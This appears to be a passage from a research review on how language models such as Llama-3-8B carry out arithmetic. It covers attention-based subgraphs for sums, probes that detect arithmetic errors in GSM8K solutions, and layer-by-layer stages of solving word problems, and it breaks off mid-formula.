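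The second tool, attention-based peeking, restricts which tokens a token may attend to. It sets the attention score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity, so its attention weight is zero. Under "self-peeking", a token can attend only to itself and the start marker. The start marker contains no number, but it stays available because models usually put a lot of attention on it and blocking it ruins performance.

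Mamidanna and colleagues also tried four simpler ways of isolating tokens in the early layers, such as self-peeking in every layer or running each token as its own prompt. All four had zero faithfulness. The early layers apparently need to compute what kind of text the tokens are in, even though they don't need to pass the numbers between tokens.

### Tracing 48 + 24 + 10

The researchers searched for the subgraph on additions of three numbers. They first averaged over more and more layers from the bottom. Faithfulness stayed high as long as the averaging ended by layer 14 (counting from 0), and collapsed when it included layer 15. They then put every token except the last under self-peeking in the remaining layers, which did no harm. Finally they reduced the number of layers in which the last token could attend to the others, and two were enough. In the resulting subgraph, 48 + 24 + 10 goes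 through three stages:

1. In layers 0 to 14, each number stays at its own position. The last token holds only the average state for a sum of three numbers.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token attends to the others and collects 48, 24 and 10.
3. In layers 17 to 31, the last token attends only to itself and the start marker, and its MLPs produce 82.

The 24 token never receives the 48, so the model can't compute 72 there and add 10 later. Mamidanna and colleagues infer that the model doesn't work through such a sum from token to token, but the subgraph shows only that it doesn't have to. The model could still form a partial sum at the last token, and *Memory or Reasoning?* (2025) reports that for some mixed expressions the final result depends on intermediate results there.

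Faithfulness here means accuracy on the prompts the full model gets right. The researchers applied the same layer settings to seven other types of expression and to Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the model.

| Expression | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
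| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The low score for A − B + C occurs in Llama-3-8B, where the full model mostly fails on the task, and disappears in Llama-3.1-8B. It is stranger that adding two numbers scores lower than adding three. Unlike the two-number prompts, the three-number prompts end in a space after the equals sign, so the model predicts the answer from a separate space token. Mamidanna and colleagues don't test whether this affects the scores.

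Very few attention heads do the transferring. Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads in total, and the researchers removed them one at a time, always choosing the head whose removal hurt performance least. With 59 heads removed, the subgraph still solved 95.5 percent of the three-number additions, and the full model solved 98.8 percent with the same number removed from these two layers. Of the five remaining heads, head 21 in layer 16 attends to the first number, head 13 in layer 15 to the second, and head 3 in layer 15 to the third. Nikankin and colleagues had already used a different method to find that the first two of these heads do the same job in two-number sums.

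In another test on the full model, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Blocking layer 13 also hurt performance on A − B + C and A − B − C, yet the subgraph solves A − B − C almost perfectly with layer 13 averaged out. Mamidanna and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps layer 13 carries information about the signs, and the averages preserve it.

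*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) found much the same boundary without any averaging. Yan took pairs of additions such as "Calculate: 212+345 =" and copied the residual stream from one, the donor, into the other, at either the last token or all the others. Through Yan's layer 16, copying the other tokens transferred the donor's answer about 99 percent of the time, and copying the last token never did. From the next layer on, the results reversed. Yan numbers the layers from 1, so the switch falls exactly where the subgraph's transfer ends.

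There are also signs that models get sums wrong when the numbers don't reach the last token. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, problems such as "Please calculate 75 + 16 - 48 =", and it got at most 12 percent right. They decoded the last token's residual stream after each attention layer to see which numbers ranked first. In 62 percent of the problems, at most one of the three numbers ever did. But this readout also often missed a number in two-number sums, which the model solves well, so it is weak evidence that a number never reached the last token.

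### Six other wordings that work and four that fail

The transfer test uses the same subgraph but changes the prompt. All figures are for Llama-3-8B, and A and B stand for numbers up to 100.

| Style | Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Subgraph's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sum | A+B= | 0.962 | 0.854 |
| | A-B= | 0.899 | 0.987 |
| Verbal sum | The sum of A and B is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | The difference of A and B is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
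| Question | What is the sum of A and B? Answer: | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| | What is the difference of A and B? Answer: | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Instruction | If you add A to B, you will get | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| | If you subtract A to B, you will get | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| Word problem | John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| | John has A cookies. He gave Jane B cookies. John now has | 0.994 | 0.020 |
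| Python | a = A; b = B; print(a + b) # should print | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| | a = A; b = B; print(a - b) # should print | 1.000 | 0.020 |

The full model solves almost all of these problems, so the failures come from the subgraph. The subgraph does no better than giving the same answer every time. If every allowed pair of numbers is equally likely, always answering 100 would get 1 percent of the additions right, and always answering 0 would get 2 percent of the subtractions right.

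Each row is a single template, however, so the 0.005 is weak evidence about other addition stories. A small rewording, such as "John has 48 cookies and Jane has 24", might give a different result. The successes are also weak evidence about other wordings, and one of them uses the ungrammatical "subtract A to B".

The scoring also counts only exact answers. A subgraph that carries 48 to the last token but not 24 scores zero, just like one that carries neither. The wrong answers would help tell these cases apart, but Mamidanna and colleagues don't report them.

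### What the cookie story needs

Mamidanna and colleagues take the failures to mean that the model needs further components to understand natural language or Python. Something outside the subgraph clearly matters, but "understanding language" is too broad a description of it, because the subgraph handles the question and instruction prompts, which are also in English.

The missing part is probably not the step that works out the operation either. The Python prompt contains a plus sign. In the cookie story, the averages supply the operation because, as the researchers describe it, they are taken over prompts that share a template and differ only in their numbers. Component C, the imaginary reader of the word "Together", would therefore still be at 1. Cheng and colleagues place the step that infers the operation at about layers 13 and 14, which are among the averaged layers, so the subgraph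 receives the result without having to compute it.

The subgraph loses any information about particular numbers that passes through a third token on its way to the last one. In all four failing prompts, each number belongs to a name (John, Jane, a or b), and the rest of the text refers to the names. None of the six successful rewordings does this. Length explains the failures less well, since the cookie story for addition has about 17 tokens and the question prompt has 15.

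There is independent evidence that models store such pairings away from the number itself. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of prompts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", summarizes earlier work finding that models gather the information about a group at the token of its last member, and later use attention to retrieve one member given another. In "John has 48 cookies", that token would be "cookies". If the last token of the story gets its 48 from there, the subgraph blocks this route, because the averaged state at "cookies" no longer distinguishes 48 from any other number. In the Python prompt, the "a" inside the print command could play the same role. This is a conjecture, since Mamidanna and colleagues didn't trace the numbers through either text.

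A more mundane possible explanation is that the numbers in word problems take the same direct route, but in other layers. The researchers searched for the best layer settings only on bare expressions, then reused the result, a transfer in layers 15 and 16, for the rewordings. They did refit the settings for two older models, and the best transfer ran from layer 9 to layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and from layer 9 to layer 16 in GPT-J, with faithfulness between 0.44 and 0.79 on two-number problems. Since the window differs this much between models, it might also differ between kinds of text.

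For Llama-3-8B, the evidence is against a simple shift in layers. In one-step word problems, Cheng and colleagues found that the numbers reach the last token around layers 15 and 16 and the calculation starts at layer 18, which are layers the subgraph already leaves open. But they measured only the last position, so the numbers could have come from either their own tokens or "cookies". Their result is also consistent with the numbers moving to a token like "cookies" before layer 15, then to the last token around layers 15 and 16.

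Refitting the settings would be a simple way to tell the two explanations apart. If the numbers travel directly but in other layers, some combination of waiting and transfer layers should restore correct answers on the cookie stories. If they travel through a third token, no combination should work under the subgraph's restrictions, because every token except the last is either averaged or confined to itself. Testing that route would require opening another connection, such as the one from "cookies" back to 48, and checking whether the correct answers return. The range for refitting is narrow, though. Even on three-number sums, faithfulness drops when transfer replaces waiting at layer 6 or earlier, because the other tokens then lose the general context they need.

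### Shared neurons at the end of different routes

The sparse subgraph fails on word problems and code, but Naganna and colleagues found late neurons in the same model that both tasks share with bare sums. Their study and the subgraph study removed nearly opposite parts of the model.

| | Mamidanna and colleagues | Naganna and colleagues (keep-only test) |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Numbers averaged out except at their own positions | Intact |
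| Attention to other tokens | Only from the last token, in layers 15 and 16 | Intact |
| MLPs from layer 16 onward | Intact | Only the shared neurons kept |
| Word problems | Fails | Close to full performance on addition and subtraction |

The findings are compatible if sums and word problems share the late computation but use different routes to get the numbers to it. The subgraph contains all the adding neurons, but in a word problem they may never receive 48 and 24. In the keep-only test they receive both, because that test leaves the route intact.

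Work on questions about dates and times supports the idea that part of the mechanism is shared. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18, and only later turns 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons in that MLP for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When they copied the relevant part of the last token's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as often as it answers such questions correctly on its own. When they copied from a question about months into a plain sum, the model answered 14 or 114 in over 60 percent of cases. These questions are also templated, and none of them is a story with two owners.

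A test of the other half has to track where the numbers go. Yan's patching design is a good starting point if one copies single positions instead of all the non-last tokens together. For example, the donor could be the cookie story with 48 and 24, and the target the same story with 11 and 7. A patch that transfers only the first number should change the target's answer from 18 to 48 + 7 = 55. If, after layer 14, a patch at the number's own token leaves the answer at 18 but a patch at "cookies" changes it to 55, then the number has already moved to "cookies", where the subgraph removes it by averaging.

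The next step is to copy activations from bare sums into stories. A researcher could run "48+24=" and copy the output of head 21 in layer 16, which carries the first number, into the last token of the story about 11 and 7. A separate run would instead copy the last token's whole residual stream after layer 16.

| Patch from "48+24=" into the story about 11 and 7 | If route and late computation are both shared | If only the late computation is shared |
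|---|---|---|
| Output of head 21 in layer 16 | 55 | Mostly stays at 18 |
| Last token's whole state after layer 16 | 72 | 72 |

An answer of 55 would be especially informative because neither prompt has that answer, so the patch can't have copied in a finished sum. The patch may have copied in the 72 in the second row, so a keep-only test with neurons chosen on bare sums alone would be better evidence of a shared late computation. These tests would need a few dozen differently worded stories, some with named owners and some without, to show whether the names cause the change in route.

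## Error probes trained on bare sums, applied to GSM8K solutions

When a model writes out its solution to a word problem, each sum it completes looks much like a bare sum. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether a finding about plain additions still holds there. They trained probes to detect errors in plain additions, rather than looking for a circuit, and then applied the same probes to written solutions of word problems.

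### Reading a digit off a circle

The main model is the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each problem is a sum of two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. After two solved examples, the model writes the whole equation, such as "327+471=798". The probes take the residual stream at the equals sign as input, one layer at a time.

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the token after the equals sign is the hundreds digit, and the probes predict only that digit. Ignoring the other digits loses little, because all but one of the model's 3,329 errors on about 320,000 sums included a wrong hundreds digit.

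*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had already read digits from activations with circular probes, which place the ten digits around a circle. In Llama-3-8B, such probes gave encouraging results even on number words, which weren't in their training data. The version that Sun and colleagues use has two learned vectors, w₁ and w₂. For a residual stream *x*, it computes

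θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x)

ŷ = 10 · θ / 2π

The two products are the vertical and horizontal coordinates of a point, and atan2 gives the point's angle. Each digit takes up 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees. Suppose the products for "327+471=" are −1.9 and −0.6. The angle is then about 252.5 degrees, so ŷ is about 7.01, which rounds to 7, the correct hundreds digit.

A linear probe, which has to place the digits along a line, did badly in every layer. A logistic probe with a separate vector for each digit did well, as did a small neural network. The circular probe used only two vectors and did about as well as both, which suggests that the model arranges the digits roughly in a circle.

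### The model's answer and the right answer

Gemma gets about 99 percent of these sums right, so Sun and colleagues picked out 800 sums, about half of which Gemma got wrong. They trained one set of probes to predict the digit Gemma was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. In the last few layers, the best probes of each kind were right more than 90 percent of the time.

The second result is more surprising because a probe that could read only the model's own answer would find the correct digit in at most half of these cases. The activations must therefore contain some information about the right answer even when the model goes on to write a wrong one.

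Sun and colleagues infer that the probe refines a partial, noisy result that the model has already computed. To test whether the probe could instead be adding the two numbers itself, they trained probes on layer 5, which recovered every digit of both numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. A probe that could add would therefore have had the digits it needed at layer 5, but the correct result became readable only much later in the model.

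They then built five error detectors. Some compare the two predicted digits and flag a disagreement. The simplest is a small network trained directly on whether the answer is right. Most exceeded 90 percent accuracy and some approached 95 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But randomly chosen sums that the model gets right are usually easy, so the small network might partly be recognizing hard sums. Comparing errors with equally hard sums that the model gets right would show how much this matters.

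### What "GSM8K" means here

The transfer test uses problems derived from GSM8K, which Sun and colleagues changed in four ways:

1. They kept only problems whose solutions need nothing but addition. The clips problem, for example, would drop out because it requires halving 48.
2. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turn each problem into a template by replacing its numbers with variables. They checked 20 of the results by hand and found no mistakes.
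3. They filled each variable with a random number from 100 to 999. In one instance, Sarah buys 771 pounds of rye flour, 611 pounds of whole-wheat flour and 505 pounds of chickpea flour, and already has 758 pounds at home.
4. They told the model to write every step as an equation of the form a+b=c.

People therefore wrote the stories, but they did not choose the numbers, the operation or the form of the solution. The third change also makes errors more frequent and easier to study. The sum 48 + 24 has no hundreds digit, and a model that gets 99 percent of three-digit sums right would presumably make few mistakes on it.

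The fourth change matters most for the transfer. In training, the probes read the equals sign in an equation that the model was writing, and in the test they read the equals sign in another such equation. Only the text before it is different. By then the model has already worked out from the story which numbers to add, so the probes can't tell us how it did that. (Probes for entities, operators and operands address that earlier stage.)

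The final set has 685 steps, one from each response, roughly balanced between right and wrong. Without further training, the error detectors trained on plain sums were about 85 percent accurate on these steps. Detectors trained on the steps themselves reached 80 to 90 percent, so training on plain sums instead reduced accuracy little, if at all.

The way the researchers picked the steps could have helped the probes trained on them. If every equation in a response was right, they took the first one; otherwise they took the first wrong one. The right examples are therefore always first equations, while many of the wrong ones come later. A probe could exploit this, since the step number is easy to read from activations. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, a different team (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the first step from later ones in Llama-3.1-8B with more than 99 percent accuracy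 in every layer. Probes trained on bare sums could not have learned this shortcut, so their transfer result is more trustworthy than the result for probes trained on the selected steps.

Steps from the same template aren't independent, and Sun and colleagues don't report how many templates the 685 steps come from, so it is harder to tell how many kinds of story the 85 percent covers.

### Free-form steps and a second model

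An appendix relaxes the fourth change by letting the model solve the same templated addition problems in a bulleted list that freely mixes words and calculations. A second language model then locates the numbers and the result in each step, and the probes are applied to the token just before the result. The probes were trained on plain sums of three- to five-digit numbers.

| Text tested | Text the probes trained on | Model's digit | Correct digit | Error detection |
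|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | Plain sums | About 92% | Over 90% | 90–95% |
| Steps written as a+b=c | The same kind of steps | About 92% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| Steps written as a+b=c | Plain sums | Not reported | Not reported | About 85% |
| Free-form steps | Plain sums | 87% | 69% | 72% |

The figures are for the best probes. Those in the last row also use the best layer for each probe, chosen on the test data, so they are slightly optimistic. Most of the drop in accuracy is on the correct digit. The probes can still read the model's own digit easily, perhaps because the model is about to write it whatever the preceding text looks like. The circular probe's accuracy drops more than the others', to 66 percent on the model's digit and 49 percent on the correct one.

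A detector with 72 percent accuracy has learned something that transfers, since guessing would give 50 percent. But it beats guessing by 22 points, compared with about 35 when the model has to write equations, so much of the success in the main test seems to depend on the fixed format.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments on Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Separate probes trained on plain sums and on structured steps again worked well. The researchers don't report whether probes trained on Phi-3's plain sums transfer to its reasoning steps, so the transfer result comes from only one model.

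### Asking the model to try again

Sun and colleagues also tried using the detector, a small network trained on plain sums, to correct mistakes. When it flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model complete the same equation again. Of the 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 correctly and 22 wrongly.

The two best messages each repaired 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8 percent), and the worst repaired 11 errors. Four of the five messages left all 22 correct answers unchanged, and the most strongly worded one made one of them wrong.

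These figures come from a set with far more errors than ordinary use, where 5.9 percent of correctly formatted steps are wrong. If the detector's accuracy here is also 85 percent, the alarm counts imply that it catches about 69 percent of errors and flags about 5 percent of correct steps. Out of 1,000 ordinary steps, it would then flag about 41 of the 59 errors and about 49 correct steps, and asking again would repair about five errors.

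The repair rate is low even though the correct digit is usually readable from the activations at the flagged step. *The Validation Gap* finds that small models compute sums and check them in largely separate parts of the network, which may explain the low rate. However, the repair experiment changes only the text, so it can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

### A shared representation is not a shared mechanism

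The 85 percent result shows that information about errors takes a similar form after "327+471=" in a plain sum and in a solution, but the model may not have computed the answer in the same way. Suppose a solution states that the total is 798 and then continues "because 327+471=". The model could copy the 7 from 798 without doing the addition. A probe for the model's digit would read 7, as it would after the plain sum, even if none of the heuristic neurons for addition had contributed.

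The probes read information from the model's activations, but they can't show which components put it there or whether later layers use it. A claim about a circuit requires an intervention, such as removing the components that produce the answer in plain sums and testing whether the model also fails on GSM8K solutions.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, shows that a value can be much easier to read from a model's activations than to control. Probes could read the carries in generated additions from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then tried to change the carries. In 527 + 341 = 868, for example, adding a carry into the tens column should change the answer to 878 and leave the other digits alone.

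Pushing the activations along the probe's direction didn't do this reliably. A more flexible method, which learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems, produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases early in the model's fine-tuning and 8 of 64 at the end. Ordinary activation patching never produced it. As Dalton notes, the interventions may have targeted the wrong places, so their failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the carries.

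Interventions on whole answers have worked better. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used wave-shaped probes related to the circular one. When a model was about to get a calculation wrong, they moved its activations towards a pattern that the probe decodes as the correct answer. This fixed up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors. So later layers use something close to what these probes decode, at least in some cases. But the researchers supplied the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have calculated it.

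### Unstructured solutions to human-written problems

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, by Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing transfer on natural problems. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ordinary solutions to the original GSM8K problems. A larger model labeled each step as right or wrong, and the researchers reviewed many of the labels by hand. For each step, they traced which internal features influenced the next token, then trained a classifier on properties of the resulting graph, such as its density and the number of active features.

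The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a random wrong step gets a higher error score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on generated multi-step expressions had an AUROC of 0.92 on more expressions of the same kind but only 0.57 on GSM8K, where a classifier trained on GSM8K reached 0.70. The GSM8K classifier had an AUROC of 0.55 on the generated expressions.

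This nearly complete failure to transfer doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues. A GSM8K step can be wrong because the model misread the story or chose the wrong operation, and training a classifier on expressions gives it no examples of such errors. Plain probes also did badly in this setting, at about 0.56, even though Zhao and colleagues trained them on GSM8K. Those probes used activations averaged over a whole step instead of activations from one well-chosen token.

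Even a probe for the value of a number can fail when the text changes. Štefánik and colleagues trained one set of probes in Llama-3.2-1B on generated math text and another on natural text, including recipes, medical codes and word problems. The first set worked only on generated text, while the second worked on both. The task was the same for both kinds of text, so different kinds of error can't explain the failure. A probe trained on uniform text can apparently rely on features that natural text lacks. This is a reason to train probes on natural text even when studying plain sums.

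Studies from 2026 mostly train their probes directly on written solutions to predict whether the final answer will be right. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with unstructured solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On problems held out from training, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across five models. The study also compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, for several problems. The wrong attempts tended to get higher error scores, so the probe doesn't only measure difficulty.

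Attempts to use the signal to improve the answers failed. Steering raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and asking the model to retry lowered it by three points. Mixing in activations from a correct attempt cut one model's accuracy from 65 percent to zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, but mixing in activations made the output incoherent, so it may be too crude to test that.

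In longer solutions, much of the signal may also be visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier given only simple features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. None of their individual probes beat a rule based on the solution's length at locating the step where the solution became unrecoverable.

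## Stages of solving a word problem, from one-step templates to templated GSM8K

To solve a word problem, a model has to work out which calculation the story requires. This step can't be studied with bare sums or with the written equations that Sun and colleagues probed. Cheng and colleagues looked for it in short stories that need one or two operations. Qu and Gomes then looked for it in GSM-Symbolic, the templated version of GSM8K, and reported a longer sequence of stages in a much larger model.

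### Setting up the sum and working it out

Cheng and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, on different text. The first measures only behavior, on the GSM8K test set and all of SVAMP, in seven instruction-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers distinguish abstraction, which means turning the story into an expression, from computation, which means calculating the result. On the clips problem, their four settings would look like this:

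| Setting | What the model gets | What it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The story with its numbers | 72 |
| Arithmetic computation | What is the value of 48 + 48/2? | 72 |
| Numerical abstraction | The story with its numbers | 48 + 48/2 |
| Symbolic abstraction | The story with x friends in April | x + x/2 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, rewrote the GSM8K problems with letters in place of numbers. The researchers checked each rewrite by putting the numbers back in and comparing the result with the known answer. GPT-4o-mini also graded the symbolic answers, and its grades matched the researchers' on 94 percent of a sample of 120.

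Without chain of thought, the models wrote the right expression for a GSM8K problem (abstraction) more often than they correctly evaluated an expression they were given (computation). Chain of thought helped computation far more than abstraction. The table gives the gain in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points.

| Setting | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
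| Arithmetic computation | 64.8 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Numerical abstraction | 15.8 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic abstraction | 11.0 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Sprague et al. (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, likewise found that much of the benefit of chain of thought comes from executing symbolic steps, though a symbolic solver executed them better.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that arithmetic, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck when models answer without writing out steps, but this depends on the length of the problem. On SVAMP, where most expressions have a single operation, even the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models calculate well, often better than they write the expression.

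The symbolic scores are also hard to interpret. Llama-3 8B writes the right symbolic expression for 45.7 percent of GSM8K problems without chain of thought and 56.7 percent with it. Chain of thought raises its accuracy on the original problems by 64.8 percentage points, so it then solves at least that share of them. Since it solves more problems with numbers than it can express in letters, the letters must add difficulty.

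Writing an expression also spreads the work over several tokens. In the clips problem, the model can write "48 +" before it deals with "half as many", whereas in the original setting it has to finish the whole calculation before it writes 72. A correct expression therefore doesn't show that the model forms the same expression internally when it answers directly.

### The operation first, then the numbers

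To see what happens in that single pass, Cheng and colleagues used their 3,600 generated problems. The 1,200 templates include 150 for each of eight expressions: x + y, x − y, x × y, x ÷ y, and four combinations of plus and minus with three numbers, with values up to 50. The templates come in matched sets. In one pair, someone who owns stuffed animals either gets more from a relative or gives some to a younger sibling. The wording varies far more than in the two cookie stories of Mamidanna and colleagues. One example pair in the paper has its addition and subtraction labels swapped, so the set may contain a few errors.

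The researchers first read the residual stream at the last token as if each layer were the final one. For a token *t*, they compute

logit(t) = ⟨W(t), LN(h)⟩

where *h* is the residual stream, LN is the model's normalization step and W(t) is the output layer's vector for *t*. If the score of "+" or "add" rises at some layer, information about the operation has probably arrived there. They then checked the layers with activation patching. To locate the operation, they paired stories that had the same numbers but different verbs, such as "buys" and "eats". To locate the numbers, they kept the operation and changed 5 and 3 to 11 and 7.

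Suppose someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. In Llama-3 8B, the last token goes through these steps:

1. Around layers 13 and 14, attention brings in the operation, and the scores of "+" and "−" move apart.
2. Around layers 15 and 16, attention brings in 5 and 3.
3. From layer 18 onward, mainly the MLPs produce 8.

This partly matches the circuit for bare sums, where the two numbers also arrive in layers 15 and 16. But in bare sums a head in layer 2 copies the operator, while in a story the operation arrives more than ten layers later, presumably because the model first has to derive it from words like "buys".

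The most informative experiment copies the last token's state, one layer at a time, from a donor problem (5 + 3 = 8) into a problem with a different operation and different numbers (11 − 7 = 4).

| Layer copied | What the donor's state should contain | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Addition, but no numbers yet | 18 becomes more likely, peaking at layer 14 |
| 15–16 | Addition, with 5 and 3 arriving | 18 becomes less likely and 8 more likely |
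| 18 | Everything needed for the sum | The model answers 8 with near certainty |

The patch can't have copied in a finished result, because 18 (11 + 7) is the answer to neither problem. In the repairs by Naganna and colleagues, it may have. The result at layer 14 is good evidence that the last token holds the operation separately from the numbers, and that later layers apply it to whatever numbers they receive.

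The donor story doesn't need to contain numbers. Cheng and colleagues copied the state from a story that called for x − y into one that called for 5 + 3. The probability of 2 rose from layer 13 and overtook that of 8 by layer 15. Donor stories that called for multiplication or division also changed the model's answer to an addition story.

In one version of this experiment, the two stories differed only in a few words. In another, the donor came from a randomly chosen template, and the effect was nearly identical. This second version is a small transfer test, and it shows that the signal at layers 13 and 14 doesn't depend on a particular wording, though the components that produce it may. The hypothetical component C from earlier, which reads the word "Together", would come before this signal, and a different component might produce the same signal from "buys".

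Both problems in every pair are still short stories written by the same language model, so the experiments don't show whether a plus sign produces the same signal as "buys". Copying the state at layer 14 from "5+3=" into the story with 11 and 7 would test this. If the answer moved towards 18, the two kinds of text would share the signal for addition even though they produce it in different ways.

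### From one-step stories to benchmark scores

The mechanism fits the behavioral results, since a model that sets up an expression before calculating it can get the setup right and the calculation wrong. But the evidence for it comes from much easier problems than those in GSM8K. Llama-3 8B solves only 16.5 percent of the generated problems with two operations, so Cheng and colleagues report two-operation results only for two Qwen models. Nobody has shown that Llama-3 8B sets up a five-step expression correctly in a single pass and then fails to calculate it, so its failures could equally come from an incomplete expression.

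Cheng and colleagues also suggest that models may score lower on variants of benchmark problems, such as GSM-Symbolic, mainly because of arithmetic errors. Their evidence comes from answers without steps, while Mirzadeh and colleagues had their models write out steps, which removes much of the arithmetic difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked the equations in Gemma-2-9B's solutions and found that 98.9 percent were right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on GSM-Symbolic. If a solution has four equations and errors are independent, the share of solutions without an arithmetic error falls by 2.3 points, from 0.989⁴ ≈ 95.7 percent to 0.983⁴ ≈ 93.4 percent. The model's score fell by 7.9 points, from 87.0 to 79.1. On a harder variant with two extra clauses, 97.1 percent of equations were right, but the model solved only 41.8 percent of the problems. Even with eight equations per solution, about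 79 percent of solutions would have no arithmetic error.

Długosz and colleagues tested the arithmetic explanation by having models write Python code, so that an interpreter did the calculations. Eight models had shown a significant change between originals and variants. The change was no longer significant in seven of them with one code prompt, and in all eight with another. But two other prompts, which only reworded the worked examples and left the arithmetic to the model, had a similar effect: the change lost significance in six models with one and seven with the other. The code result is therefore weak evidence that arithmetic was responsible.

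Arithmetic errors explain even less of the failure when the variant adds an irrelevant clause. In an example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini did every calculation correctly, but both wrongly subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

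### Four stages in Llama-3.3-70B

Qu and Gomes argue that a two-stage account based on synthetic one-step problems can't explain such failures. The criticism is slightly too strong, since Cheng and colleagues did study some two-step problems, but it is fair for Llama. Qu and Gomes used GSM-Symbolic and Llama-3.3-70B, an instruction-tuned model with 80 layers, and divided the process into four stages. The table shows these stages for the clips problem. A probe accuracy of 0.5 is chance.

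| Stage | Ends at layer | Result on the clips problem | Similarity between problems | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | A number sold, then half as many; total wanted | Falls across templates | Story words fall from 0.78 to 0.53 |
| Operation planning | 36 | x + x/2 | Falls across templates | No clear change |
| Operand binding | 40 | 48 + 48/2 | Falls within templates | Numbers rise from chance to 0.77 |
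| Computation | 80 | 72 | Falls both within and across templates | Answer rises from chance to 0.93 |

The similarity and probe results come from the token just before the final answer, with the model answering directly. Qu and Gomes used the 1,200 instances, from 75 templates, that the model got right. These are about 24 percent of the 5,000 problems in GSM-Symbolic and are probably the easier ones. With chain of thought, the model solves 95 percent.

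To find the boundaries, the researchers compared residual streams by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Two instances of one template need the same operations but have different numbers. While these instances stay similar and different templates become less similar, the model is probably adding information about the kind of problem. At layer 40, instances of the same template also become less similar, as they would if the model added information about their numbers at that layer. The researchers used a fixed rule to detect sudden drops in similarity rather than choosing the layers by eye. However, layer 80 is a boundary only because it is the last layer, and the "computation" stage covers half of the network.

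The probes support most of these labels. After layer 22, they can no longer recover which names and objects were in the story, but they can recover which operators the problem needs. The operators therefore become readable before the planning stage begins, which makes the boundary between the first two stages less sharp than their names suggest. A plan is still more than a set of operators, since 48 + 48/2 and (48 + 48)/2 use the same ones. Qu and Gomes didn't probe for the whole plan, because a problem has many equivalent formulas and a probe needs a single right label. The probes show nothing new at layer 36.

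Qu and Gomes used activation patching instead, with pairs of problems that differ by one required operation. The longer problems come from GSM-P1, a variant of GSM-Symbolic with an extra clause. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute and $0.50 after ten minutes, and the extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes. They added a harmless clause to the shorter problem so that both had the same number of tokens. This gave 3,763 pairs, from 87 templates, in which the model solved both versions.

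In the first experiment they ran the longer problem, but at one layer they overwrote the states of all its question tokens with those from the shorter problem. The model then wrote its own solution. The effect is

ρ = (patched − longer) / (shorter − longer)

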